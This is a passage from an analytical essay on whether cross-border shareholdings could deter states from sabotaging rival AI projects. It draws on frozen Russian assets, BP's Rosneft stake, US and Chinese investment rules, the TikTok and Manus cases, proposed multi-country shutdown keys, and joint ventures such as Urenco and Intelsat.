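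Most of the European part is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. As Russia's bonds matured, Euroclear invested the cash it received but could not pay out. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) puts Euroclear's holding at €204 billion and its interest for the first nine months of 2026 at €3.6 billion, or about 2.4% a year. Most of the interest goes to the EU to support Ukraine, with €8 billion paid since July 2024. The European Commission argues that the interest does not belong to Russia. An unnamed Belgian legal source, cited in Soha's *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về*, compared this to saying that interest on a bank deposit does not belong to the customer.

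European governments have argued more about the assets themselves. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lending Ukraine €90 billion against them, to be repaid only after Russia paid compensation for war damage. Belgium wanted guarantees that it would not bear the cost alone if Russia won a lawsuit, and Germany was ready to provide €50 billion of them, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU removes obstacle behind Belgium blocking Ukraine loan backed by Russian assets* (2025). Russia's central bank called the plan a breach of sovereign immunity, the principle that protects a state's property from foreign courts and governments. OSW's *A bitter compromise over the EU’s financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025) reports that EU leaders dropped the plan at their summit that month and agreed to borrow the €90 billion jointly instead.

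In December 2025, the EU made its freeze on Russian central bank assets harder to end. Until then, all 27 governments had to renew it every six months, so a single veto could have released the money. On 12 December, the EU used an emergency power that needs only a qualified majority to immobilise the assets indefinitely (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*).

In May 2026, a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about $225 billion. In July the EU changed its sanctions rules so that European courts can forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU, according to Kommersant's *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). The central bank then asked a Brussels court to seize documents that the bank thinks will show Euroclear helped write the change. The Commission is again looking for ways to fund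 Ukraine, but officials told the Kyiv Independent that using the frozen assets was "at the bottom" of its list.

### Blocked accounts and forced sales

Russia retaliated against Western investors. Under a presidential decree of March 2022, Russian companies pay money owed to owners from "unfriendly" countries into restricted rouble accounts, known as type C accounts. The owners can spend this money on Russian taxes, Russian government bonds and bank fees, but on little else, according to *Foreclosing “C”-type accounts* by the Russian law firm ALRUD. ALRUD says the accounts are meant to preserve assets that Russia could later exchange for its own assets abroad.

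Companies that ran factories in Russia had less protection. In July 2023 the Russian government put the local businesses of Danone, a French food company, and Carlsberg, a Danish brewer, under "temporary management" by its property agency (Fortune, 2023). Danone was forced to sell its Russian business to a pro-Kremlin businessman in May 2024, according to RTÉ. Russia often let Western companies sell their businesses there only at a steep discount.

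Carlsberg had been trying to sell its Russian brewer, Baltika, when the government took control. Carlsberg's chief executive said the Kremlin had "stolen our business in Russia", according to The Grocer, and the company wrote off the brewer's whole value. It also cancelled the licences that let Baltika make brands such as Tuborg.

The two sides settled in December 2024. A company run by a Baltika vice-president bought the brewer in a deal that the government approved at 34 billion roubles, about $321 million. Carlsberg received about 2.3 billion Danish kroner and kept full ownership of its businesses in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, in which Baltika had held shares, according to Interfax (2025). Carlsberg probably recovered something because, like the owners of the Nobel-Dynamite Trust, it still had things to exchange, in this case brands to license and lawsuits to drop.

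### BP's share of Rosneft

BP's 19.75% holding in Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, is the closest of these cases to a strategic stake in a rival's AI project. It is just under the 20% that Bostrom suggests as a possible limit for one country. BP acquired most of it in 2013 by selling Rosneft BP's half of TNK-BP, a joint venture in which BP had quarrelled with its Russian partners. The deal replaced those partners with the Russian state and gave BP a long-term share of the country's oil.

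BP nominated two of Rosneft's directors, one of them BP's own chief executive, and told its shareholders that it had "significant influence" over the company. Rosneft accounted for a third of BP's reported oil and gas production and about half of its reserves. It paid BP $640 million in dividends in 2021, and analysts expected $1.8 billion for 2022, according to Argus Media.

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, BP (2022) announced that it would give up its stake in Rosneft and that both of its directors on Rosneft's board were resigning. Britain's business secretary had spoken to BP's chief executive two days earlier, according to Morningstar's *BP says financial guidance intact despite Rosneft stake exit*. Rosneft blamed political pressure for the exit, while BP's board said the decision was in its shareholders' long-term interests.

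BP took a charge of more than $24 billion. This overstates its 2022 loss, because about $11 billion of the charge was exchange-rate losses since 2013 that BP had already deducted from its net worth. BP had valued the shares at about $14 billion in its accounts.

BP said it would give up its stake in Rosneft, but it has not managed to sell it. It cannot trade the shares on the Moscow exchange, and Russia still lists it as an owner. In October 2022 Rosneft's chief executive, Igor Sechin, called BP a "shadow" shareholder and said the company had transferred $700 million of dividends to BP's account. The money went into a type C account, and BP said it had received nothing. Ukrainian officials and campaigners nevertheless accused BP of profiting from the war.

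Rosneft's dividends have continued. Interfax's *СД "Роснефти" рекомендовал финальные дивиденды за 2025 год* (2026) gives the payments per share, which imply about 107 billion roubles for BP's holding for 2024 and another 29 billion for 2025, including a final payment that the board recommended in May 2026. In its 2025 accounts, BP still valued the shares at zero and recognised none of the dividends for 2023 to 2025.

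| Stake | Ownership | Income | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's reserves at Euroclear | Still Russia's | Mostly goes to Ukraine | Frozen indefinitely |
| BP's shares in Rosneft | Still BP's | Blocked in Russia | BP values them at zero |
| Carlsberg's Baltika | Sold in 2024 | Ended | Carlsberg recovered some cash and two foreign businesses |
| Danone's Russian business | Sold in 2024 | Ended | A pro-Kremlin businessman bought it |

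### Whether the stakes deterred anyone

BP's shares in Rosneft gave Britain a reason not to damage the company or the Russian economy, while Russia's reserves abroad gave Moscow a reason not to provoke the countries that held them.

BP's stake did little to restrain Britain, which joined the sanctions at once. If Rosneft's account of political pressure is right, the government had more influence over BP than BP had over it. BP could also afford the loss, since it kept its plans for dividends and share buybacks unchanged. But BP is a private company, so its case is weaker evidence about stakes owned by the state itself.

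Russia's reserves may have restrained it before 2022, even though they did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine that year. The reserves grew between the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and 2022, and Russia did not attempt a full-scale invasion in that time. It may have held back partly because it feared losing the money and partly because its military was not prepared. The best evidence would be records of what Vladimir Putin's advisers told him about sanctions, but those are secret.

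Reserves are also a weaker test of deterrence than shares in the target would be. Ukraine held none of Russia's reserves, so the invasion did not directly reduce their value, and Russia would lose them only if other governments chose to intervene.

### The argument that Russia did not expect the freeze

Defenders of economic deterrence can reply that a threat works only if the other side believes it beforehand. After Russia annexed Crimea, Western governments sanctioned companies and officials but did not freeze the central bank's reserves. Before the 2022 invasion, they promised severe sanctions without openly threatening to freeze the reserves.

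Russia seems to have prepared for American sanctions but not for Europe freezing its reserves. By the start of 2022 it had cut the dollar's share of its reserves to about a tenth, but it still kept about a third in euros. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March that nobody predicting Western sanctions had imagined the freeze. Lavrov had an obvious reason to make the freeze sound outrageous, but Russia would probably have held fewer euros if it had expected Europe to block them.

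The loss Russia expected from invading depended on how likely it thought a freeze was. If it put the chance at 10%, its expected loss was $30 billion. If it was certain of a freeze, the loss was $300 billion, about a sixth of its annual economic output. The invasion therefore shows that an unexpected penalty did not deter Russia, but not whether a clear threat would have.

If Western governments had clearly threatened a freeze, Russia could have moved its euros into yuan, or into gold stored at home, within months. A threatened freeze deters a government that cannot move its assets in time, but it encourages governments that can to move them first.

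### Freezing compared with confiscation

A freeze gives the owner a reason to negotiate. Suppose Russia thought that a peace settlement would give it a 25% chance of recovering €200 billion, and that it had no chance otherwise. The frozen money would make the settlement worth €50 billion more to Russia. If Europe had already confiscated and spent the money, Russia would not have that incentive, and Europe could no longer threaten to confiscate the money if Russia escalated the war.

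The American freeze of Iranian assets shows how this can work. Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in November 1979. Ten days later, after Iran said it would withdraw its deposits from American banks, President Carter froze about $12 billion. In January 1981 Iran released the remaining hostages under an agreement that also returned some of the money. The first transfer was about $8 billion, but most of it repaid bank loans or covered disputed debts, and Iran received less than $3 billion directly.

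The freeze on Iranian assets came too late to prevent the hostage-taking but helped to end it. Iran had other reasons to settle, including its war with Iraq and the arrival of a new American president. The United States also wanted something specific that Iran could deliver in a day.

Europe is asking Russia for much more. The EU plans to keep the assets frozen until Moscow pays reparations, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). The World Bank estimated in 2022 that rebuilding Ukraine would cost at least £288 billion, according to Global Witness' *What BP could do with its £580m wartime Russian oil profits*. That is more than the €210 billion frozen in the EU, so if Russia had to pay the full cost to get its money back, it would be better off abandoning the money. The assets would then serve mainly as security for Ukraine's claim.

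A negotiated settlement could free Russia's frozen assets on easier terms. The original draft of an American-backed peace plan would have released them, and Euronews (2025) reports that the freeze was made indefinite partly out of fear that Washington might use the money in its own deal with Moscow. The freeze preserved the allies' leverage over Russia, but they did not agree on how to use it.

Confiscation could also have given Ukraine €200 billion for its defence, which might have affected the war more than the hope of a refund affected Moscow. Europe held back partly because of the risk to its own institutions. Euroclear's chief executive warned in November 2026 that handing over the assets could bankrupt the company, according to Moscow 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026).

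This restraint is mildly encouraging for cross-ownership. After more than four years of war, Russia still has legal title to its reserves, whereas governments in the First World War sold much of the enemy property they seized. But a frozen stake in an AI company might be of little use if its owner recovered it only after the race was over, and the host country would have had the company's technology to itself in the meantime.

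### What other governments learned

Gold stored at home is one of the few reserves that a foreign government cannot freeze. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of it in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice their yearly average over the previous decade. China's reported holdings of US Treasury bonds also kept falling.

The freeze is only one possible explanation. Inflation and rising gold prices also made gold attractive, and the fall in China's Treasury holdings had begun years before the invasion.

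The dollar's share of disclosed global reserves fell only about one percentage point between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024, to just under 58%. A country worried about American sanctions gains little by switching to euros, pounds or yen, because the issuers of all three joined the freeze. Most governments appear to have decided that the dollar was still worth the risk, though those most likely to face sanctions had the strongest reason to reduce that risk.

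That pattern would make AI shares a weaker deterrent. The government whose restraint mattered most, one that expected to clash with Washington, would be the least willing to buy a large stake in an American laboratory. It also could not protect the stake by keeping it at home, as it can with gold, because the laboratory's assets and the courts that enforce shareholders' rights would be in the United States.

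### The honour probability in a crisis

The value of h depends on who owns the stake. A Qatari state investor owns 18.46% of Rosneft, nearly as much as BP, and holds the same kind of share. But Qatar is not on Russia's list of unfriendly countries, so the rules that block BP's dividends do not apply to it. A stake meant to prevent sabotage would belong to a rival, whose position in a crisis would be closer to BP's.

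It also changes quickly. BP valued its stake at $14 billion at the end of 2021 and at nothing a few months later. An estimate of h based on share prices or dividends in calm years would have been far too high for the period when the stake was supposed to matter.

In the payoff example, a 25% stake was just enough to deter state A when A estimated h at 50%. If a crisis cut h to 10%, A's expected loss on the shares would fall from 5 to 1, and A would attack. The same crisis might also make A more afraid of B's success, which would increase its motive for sabotage while the stake deterred it less.

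The threat of losing its shares could still restrain A if B would honour them only while A behaved well. Suppose A's shares are worth 100, and A thinks they have a 90% chance of surviving if it holds back but a 10% chance if B catches it attacking. Getting caught would then cost A 80 on average. If relations were already so bad that the shares had only a 30% chance of surviving even if A held back, getting caught would cost it 20.

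Freezing a rival's assets early in a confrontation therefore removes some of the deterrent. Russia still has a reason to want its reserves back, but Europe can no longer threaten to freeze them. Shares in a rival's AI project would deter a government from sabotage only if it believed the shares would remain safe during a serious dispute as long as it did not attack. After 2022, a rival of the United States or Europe has less reason to believe that.

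## Investment bans and forced sales that remove cross-border AI ownership

The United States and China already restrict each other's investors in peacetime, whereas Western governments froze Russia's reserves only after it invaded Ukraine. Outbound investment rules limit what a country's citizens and firms may invest in abroad, and inbound rules limit what foreigners may own in the country. Together they prevent most large stakes in a rival's AI companies and occasionally force investors to sell existing ones.

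### American money in Chinese AI

President Biden ordered the first American rules on outbound investment in advanced technology in August 2023, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The US Treasury Department's regulation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, classifies AI investments by the system's purpose and the number of operations used to train it. Americans may not invest in Chinese developers of AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. They may invest in developers of some less powerful systems if they notify the Treasury. The rules do not cover smaller systems for ordinary uses.

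In December 2025, Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which gave the programme its own basis in statute rather than only a presidential order. The act also added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered, though existing sanctions already restricted investment in most of them.

On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed new regulations to implement the act. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that they would replace the AI categories with a single ban on covered investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. The Treasury argues that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", and that it has become harder to separate military from civilian uses. The proposal calls all AI "super intelligence", as a September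 2026 executive order requires, so the ban would cover far more than systems that outperform people.

| What the Chinese company does | Rules since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Develops AI for military use, intelligence or mass surveillance | Investment banned | Investment banned |
| Trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
| Trains a general model with 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations | Allowed with notification | Banned |
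| Trains a smaller model for ordinary commercial use | Allowed | Banned |
| Sells a product that extends another company's model | Usually allowed | Banned |
| Uses bought-in AI only for its own internal work | Allowed | Allowed |

The ban would cover convertible notes, some loans, new facilities and joint ventures as well as share purchases, so an American company would probably be unable to build a jointly owned data centre with a Chinese AI developer. An offshore company could count as Chinese if its managers ran it mainly from China.

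The US Treasury Department's proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that investors sent about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. The Treasury expects the new rules to affect about 200 deals a year, according to The Tribune's *US Treasury proposes expanding investment curbs on Chinese AI, biotech firms* (2026). The Treasury based this estimate on about 300 known investments over three years and an allowance for unreported ones.

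According to The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), investors who break the proposed rules could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and the Treasury could force them to sell. The first penalty under the existing rules was $200,000, for a company that failed to report a subsidiary's $92,500 investment.

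Public comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026, and the act requires final rules by 13 March 2027. The Treasury could still narrow the ban, but it published the proposal only a month after the United States and China extended their trade truce. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) concludes that technological competition will set hard limits on President Trump's willingness to make deals with China.

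### What Americans could still buy

The main exemption under both the current and the proposed rules is for listed shares. McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* explains that Americans may buy securities that trade on an exchange in any country, or over the counter, as long as the purchase gives them no rights beyond standard minority shareholder protections. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so an American fund can own part of either. Separate American rules, in force since 2021, ban Americans from buying listed shares in certain companies that Washington links to China's military or surveillance industries, including the chipmaker SMIC.

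The exemption depends on the buyer's rights, not the size of the purchase, so an American fund could in principle buy a large passive stake in a listed Chinese laboratory. It could not obtain the board seat or access to technical information that venture capital investors often negotiate.

Investors may also put up to $2 million into a foreign fund that invests in Chinese AI, or more if the fund agrees by contract not to use their money for banned deals. New exemptions for bank lending and underwriting would protect some of the fees that Wall Street earns from Chinese companies. A new exemption for deals of up to $50,000 would not help AI investors, because it covers only deals that require notification and the proposal bans AI deals outright.

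The new rules would not force Americans to sell what they already own, but Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) notes that they would cover later investments in the same company, unless the investor had already made a binding commitment. Existing stakes would therefore shrink as the companies issued new shares. An investor with 15% of a private Chinese developer would own about 9% after five share issues that each increased the total number of shares by 10%.

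### Foreign money in American AI

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some smaller investments, including those in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. A small investment qualifies if it gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a board seat or observer, or a part in important decisions.

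CFIUS can approve a deal, require protections such as limits on access to data, or recommend that the president block it. Companies often give up before the president decides. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), companies withdrew 58 notices after CFIUS began a full investigation, mostly because it told them the deal posed a national security risk. Most refiled, but companies abandoned ten deals, seven of them because CFIUS could find no suitable protections or the parties refused its terms.

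Incorporating in the United States does not exempt a foreign-controlled company from CFIUS review, Troutman Pepper Locke warns, because CFIUS still treats the company as foreign. In January 2026, Trump ordered HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up chip assets it had bought in 2024 for about $3 million.

Passive investors have more freedom. CFIUS does not treat a purchase as a takeover if the buyer ends up with 10% or less of the votes and wants only a passive investment. Trump's investment policy of February 2025 promised to restrict Chinese investment in American technology but welcomed passive investment from all countries. It also promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries, on condition that they avoid partnerships with America's adversaries. The Treasury followed up on faster reviews in February 2026 with its *Request for Information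 Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*. If the condition on partnerships survives, a Gulf fund might have to choose between American and Chinese AI companies, even though a fund that owned parts of both would have a reason to want neither harmed.

### The forced sale of TikTok

The best-known forced sale concerned TikTok, the video app owned by ByteDance, which is also one of China's leading AI developers. CFIUS examined ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, an app that became part of TikTok, and in August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and the government did not enforce it.

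In April 2024, Congress passed a law banning app stores from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. The law's supporters feared that Beijing could obtain data on about 170 million American users or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, citing the concern about data. Trump postponed enforcement several times while he sought a buyer.

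The TikTok sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15% of a new American joint venture. ByteDance lost control but kept 19.9%. Its stake is just under 20% because the law treats a company as under a foreign adversary's control if investors from that country own 20% or more. ByteDance also kept responsibility for some of the app's commercial activities in the United States, including advertising and online shopping.

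The case is also a rare test of whether foreign ownership protects a company. ByteDance says that global institutional investors, including several large American funds, own about 60% of it, yet Congress passed the law by a wide margin. Those investors may have helped cause the delays and the compromise that followed, but TikTok's popularity with voters could explain both. The case is weak evidence about secret sabotage, since the sale was a public dispute that gave investors years to lobby.

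### China's order to undo the Manus sale

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding. Its founders built the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus in a deal worth more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese investors would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China.

In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale of Manus to Meta complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Newspapers reported in March that the authorities had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April the government prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, and the companies separated in August.

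The order matters more as a precedent than for any shared interest it broke, since Meta had planned to own Manus outright and remove its Chinese investors. An American buyer can now expect Beijing to claim authority over an AI company with Chinese founders even after the company has moved abroad, which lowers the honour probability h before any crisis begins. The travel ban on the founders also suggests how Beijing could enforce an order against a company outside its territory.

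A refund could not fully reverse the deal either. Meta may have learned much about Manus's methods and staff before April. A government that fears losing know-how therefore has a strong reason to block such a deal before it closes, and both governments have moved toward doing so. According to press reports in 2026, Beijing told leading Chinese AI companies to get official approval before accepting American money.

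US and Chinese rules can apply to the same company. A company like Manus, which builds an agent on other companies' models, would count as an AI developer under the October proposal. If its managers still ran it mainly from China, the US government could ban Americans from investing in it, and the Chinese government could refuse to let them buy it.

### What the governments leave out

The American case for limiting outbound investment is that money brings know-how. The US Treasury Department says American investment often comes with "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed, such as management advice and contacts. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies". Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense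 of Democracies, a think tank, argues in KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as technology transfers can.

This argument is strong for venture capital, where the investor's help may matter as much as the money, but much weaker for listed shares. Someone who buys shares on an exchange usually pays another investor, so the company receives no new money and no advice, though a higher share price may help it raise money later. That makes the exemption for listed shares easy to defend on security grounds.

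The argument for limiting inbound investment is that ownership brings access and influence, which could help an attacker. This argument does not justify limits on shares that carry neither, and American policy mostly does not restrict such shares.

Neither argument accounts for how a stake changes its owner's incentives. American shares in a Chinese laboratory give Washington a reason not to sabotage it, so limits on outbound investment remove a restraint on Washington. Security officials may see that as a benefit. But Chinese shares in an American laboratory would restrain Beijing, so Washington gives up some protection for its own companies when it limits those shares. Beijing likewise gives up some protection when it keeps American money out of Chinese AI, because Washington then has less to lose by attacking.

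Officials on either side could reply that they are giving up very little, since private investors may not influence a security ministry and their shares may not survive a crisis. That is a reasonable argument for limiting small private stakes, but it does not settle whether the two governments should allow large state-owned ones.

### How much restraint survives

The cross-border holdings that the law still allows are mainly passive stakes in listed companies, which are easy to sell and give their owners almost no say in the company. In the payoff example, state A needed an effective stake of 12.5% to be deterred. If private American investors owned the shares and their government gave their losses a fifth of their full weight, they would need to own 62.5% of the Chinese company for the same deterrent effect, even if they were certain to be paid. If there were a 50% chance that their claims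 would be honoured, they would need 125%, which is impossible.

State ownership would work better, but the limits on votes would still matter. A 10% stake in Anthropic would cost a Chinese state fund about $110 billion at the offer price, roughly a fifth of China's reported Treasury holdings. China could afford that, but CFIUS might well dispute that such a large stake in a leading laboratory was passive. Even if the fund was sure of being paid, 10% would fall just short of the 12.5% required in the example. If the fund put its chance of being paid, h, at 50%, the stake would have only two-fifths of the required effect.

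A smaller stake could still change a close decision. If B's success would harm A by 20 instead of 30, A would gain 8 from the attack and expect to lose 7. An effective stake of 2.5%, such as a 5% holding with a 50% chance of paying out, would offset the difference. The law therefore allows stakes that could deter a government that only slightly favors an attack, but hardly any that could deter one frightened of losing the race.

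Larger private stakes would require the governments to make exceptions. Current American rules let the Treasury exempt a deal it considers in the national interest, and Beijing could approve American investment under its own reported requirement. A swap of large shareholdings would need approval from both governments while each is making its rules stricter.

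## Designing stakes that survive a crisis

If Washington and Beijing approved an exchange of large shareholdings, each would still need a reason to believe its shares would pay out in a confrontation. Several legal and technical devices might give them one. In the payoff model, state A attacks B's project when Δp(L − s·h·W) exceeds c + a(R + T). A device therefore helps if it protects A's effective stake (s·h), raises the threshold for attacking (c + a(R + T)), or reduces the damage an attack can do (Δp).

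### Legal and financial protection

A custodian in a neutral country could hold A's shares and collect the dividends, so that B could not stop payment just by ordering its own banks to block it. This should raise h. Neutral custody helped end the Iranian hostage crisis in 1981. The United States moved Iranian money to an account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England, and Iran received its part once Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left.

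That custodian held cash, which it could pay out by itself, but a custodian of AI shares has only a claim on a company in B's territory. B could still strip that company of its profits or its work. Neutral countries can also take sides, as Switzerland did when it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022.

B could deposit cash with the custodian as security, but A should be able to claim it only if the project succeeded and B withheld A's share of the profits. If A could also collect after the project failed, A would lose nothing by sabotaging it.

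Governments also sign investment treaties, promising to compensate foreign owners for any property they take and to let those owners bring claims to international arbitrators. The United States and China have no such treaty. Even a clear ruling can fail to protect an owner. In September 2025 an arbitration tribunal ordered Niger not to sell uranium from a mine that the French company Orano had lost control of the year before. Niger's military leader claimed a right to sell to "whoever wants to buy", according to World Nuclear News' *Niger reveals plans to sell Somaïr uranium*, and Orano later learned from media reports that a shipment had left the mine. Arbitration mainly helps owners who can wait, and an AI race might end before the tribunal rules.

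A lock-up, which forbids an owner to sell for a fixed period, keeps s from falling just before an attack. In an earlier example, A escaped deterrence by first selling four-fifths of its shares. If A could sell only a tenth of its original holding each quarter, after public notice, those sales would take two years and B would see them coming. The contract would also have to ban hedging. A lock-up also stops an innocent owner from selling when it sees h falling, so A would probably demand a lower price before agreeing to one.

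Passive shares mainly protect B, because they give A no inside access, so B has one less reason to cancel them. A cap on each country's share weakens deterrence by limiting s, but it leaves room for other foreign owners, whom B would offend if it cancelled all foreign shares at once. However, B could single out A, just as Russia blocked BP's dividends but not Qatar's.

Spreading data centres across several jurisdictions raises h, because B cannot seize what lies outside its territory. It also lowers Δp, since an attack on one of four equal sites leaves three-quarters of the compute. Bostrom would keep some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad too. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and each new host country could copy them or seize the site. The Gulf strikes showed that a host can also come under attack for reasons unrelated to AI. A corrupted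 model would affect every site that ran it.

The last device is wide share ownership among elites, which could raise h in B and increase the weight that A's government gives to private losses. Bostrom compares AI companies with American defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts. AI companies will employ few people for their size and may be blamed for lost jobs, so he would give influential people shares instead. Because the public might resent a company owned only by private investors, he suggests that states and pension funds hold part of it. A government could still spare its favourites while cancelling everyone else's shares, and elite ownership in A would do little to prevent secret attacks.

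### Shutdown keys

Bostrom's most unusual mechanism would let other countries punish a host that broke its promises. Each of M countries would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages that nobody else can forge, and would regularly send a signed message to the project's data centres. The centres would run only while at least N valid messages arrive.

With M = 9 and N = 4, the data centres keep running if five countries withhold their messages, because four still arrive, but they stop if six withhold. In general, M − N + 1 countries must withhold to stop them. This setup therefore matches Bostrom's example, in which no country can stop the project alone but any two-thirds of them can. If M stays at 9, any three countries could stop it with N = 7, and any one could with N = 9.

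The protection this gives A depends on who holds the other keys. Suppose B cancels A's shares, and each of the nine countries independently has a 70% chance of withholding its message in protest. The chance that at least six do so, causing a halt, is 73%. If B would lose 40 from a halt, its expected loss is 29, more than the 25 it would gain by cancelling a quarter of a project worth 100. If each country has only a 50% chance of protesting, the chance of a halt falls to 25% and the expected loss to 10, so B cancels the shares. If four of the nine are B's allies and would sign no matter what B did, the keys give A no protection.

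A switch that can stop every data centre is also a target for attack. Six governments could use it to hold back a competitor, and a short halt would cost them little as shareholders. An attacker could also bypass the voting rule by blocking the messages in transit or corrupting the software that checks them, which would stop every data centre whatever the value of N. Stealing keys would not stop the project, because a thief could only sign extra messages. Nvidia raised a similar concern in 2025, when it denied that its chips contained kill switches and warned that such features would help hackers.

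Making the switch harder to trigger by accident weakens its threat to the host. If each message stayed valid for 30 days, a network failure would do no harm, but B would have up to 30 days after cancelling the shares to finish training a model or remove the switch. Because B controls the buildings, the check would probably have to be inside the chips, where a single flaw could affect every site.

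A halt through the keys would at least be reversible, and everyone could see which countries had withheld their messages. Governments alarmed by a reckless project might use the switch instead of bombing a data centre. But a host that accepted the keys to protect shareholders might not accept them for stopping reckless projects, or vice versa.

### Four jointly owned ventures

Among the strategic technologies that states have shared, uranium enrichment is the most similar in kind to AI, because the same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

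The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the enrichment company Urenco, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest (Urenco, *GRI Index 2025*). The owners keep Urenco's most sensitive knowledge in a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which controls the classified centrifuge designs (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Urenco and Orano each own half of ETC. Governments had to sign new treaties before Urenco could send classified information to its American plant and before the French could buy into ETC (Urenco, *Annual Report 2022*). Secrecy has failed at least once. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

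In June 2026 Britain formally asked Urenco to help it make reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Urenco's founding treaty forbids it to make such uranium for weapons but not for reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The treaties also give the partners no power to stop Britain from building a separate military plant. But that plant would need ETC's centrifuges, and the Netherlands, Germany or France could veto their supply through its representatives at ETC. Part-ownership thus gives the partners a power that the treaties do not. They seem unlikely to use it. The Dutch government said that Urenco had to cooperate and that Britain's plans would contribute to collective security.

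Eurodif, which five countries founded in 1973 to enrich uranium in France, gave its foreign partners fuel and profits but no technology. Iran lent $1 billion for the plant in 1974, which entitled it to buy 10% of the output, and paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Iran also indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif through its 40% stake in Sofidif, a company that held 25% of Eurodif (Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*).

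After the 1979 revolution, Iran cancelled its contract and asked for its loan back, while French companies demanded compensation. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) concerns the companies' attempt to seize the loan repayments due to Iran. France repaid $330 million under an agreement that Iran's parliament approved in 1987, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987). By the final settlement in 1991, Iran had recovered $1.6 billion, including interest. American prices had more than doubled since 1974, so that sum was worth about 60% of what Iran had lent.

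By then Iran wanted the uranium, and its last-minute request for some had delayed the settlement, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel. Iran kept its shares, but they gave it no right to uranium or technology, and in 2007 France blocked a dividend under UN sanctions, as the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed. Sofidif still existed at the end of 2025, with Orano holding 60% (Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025*).

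Iran has used the episode to justify enriching its own uranium. Passive stakes carry this risk because an owner that gets neither the product nor reliable dividends has a stronger reason to build a rival project.

Intelsat shared much more, giving its members free access to all its inventions and technical data, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. Armed forces kept their own classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to learn from them.

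Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which was first estimated from international telephone traffic. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so these decisions also needed some European support. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and contracts, so the Europeans could only delay those.

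Intelsat's permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, stayed small, and before its privatisation in 2001 Intelsat lost more business to its own members' regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables than to Intersputnik. No confrontation broke Intelsat up, but its main partners were allies and it never had to survive a war between them.

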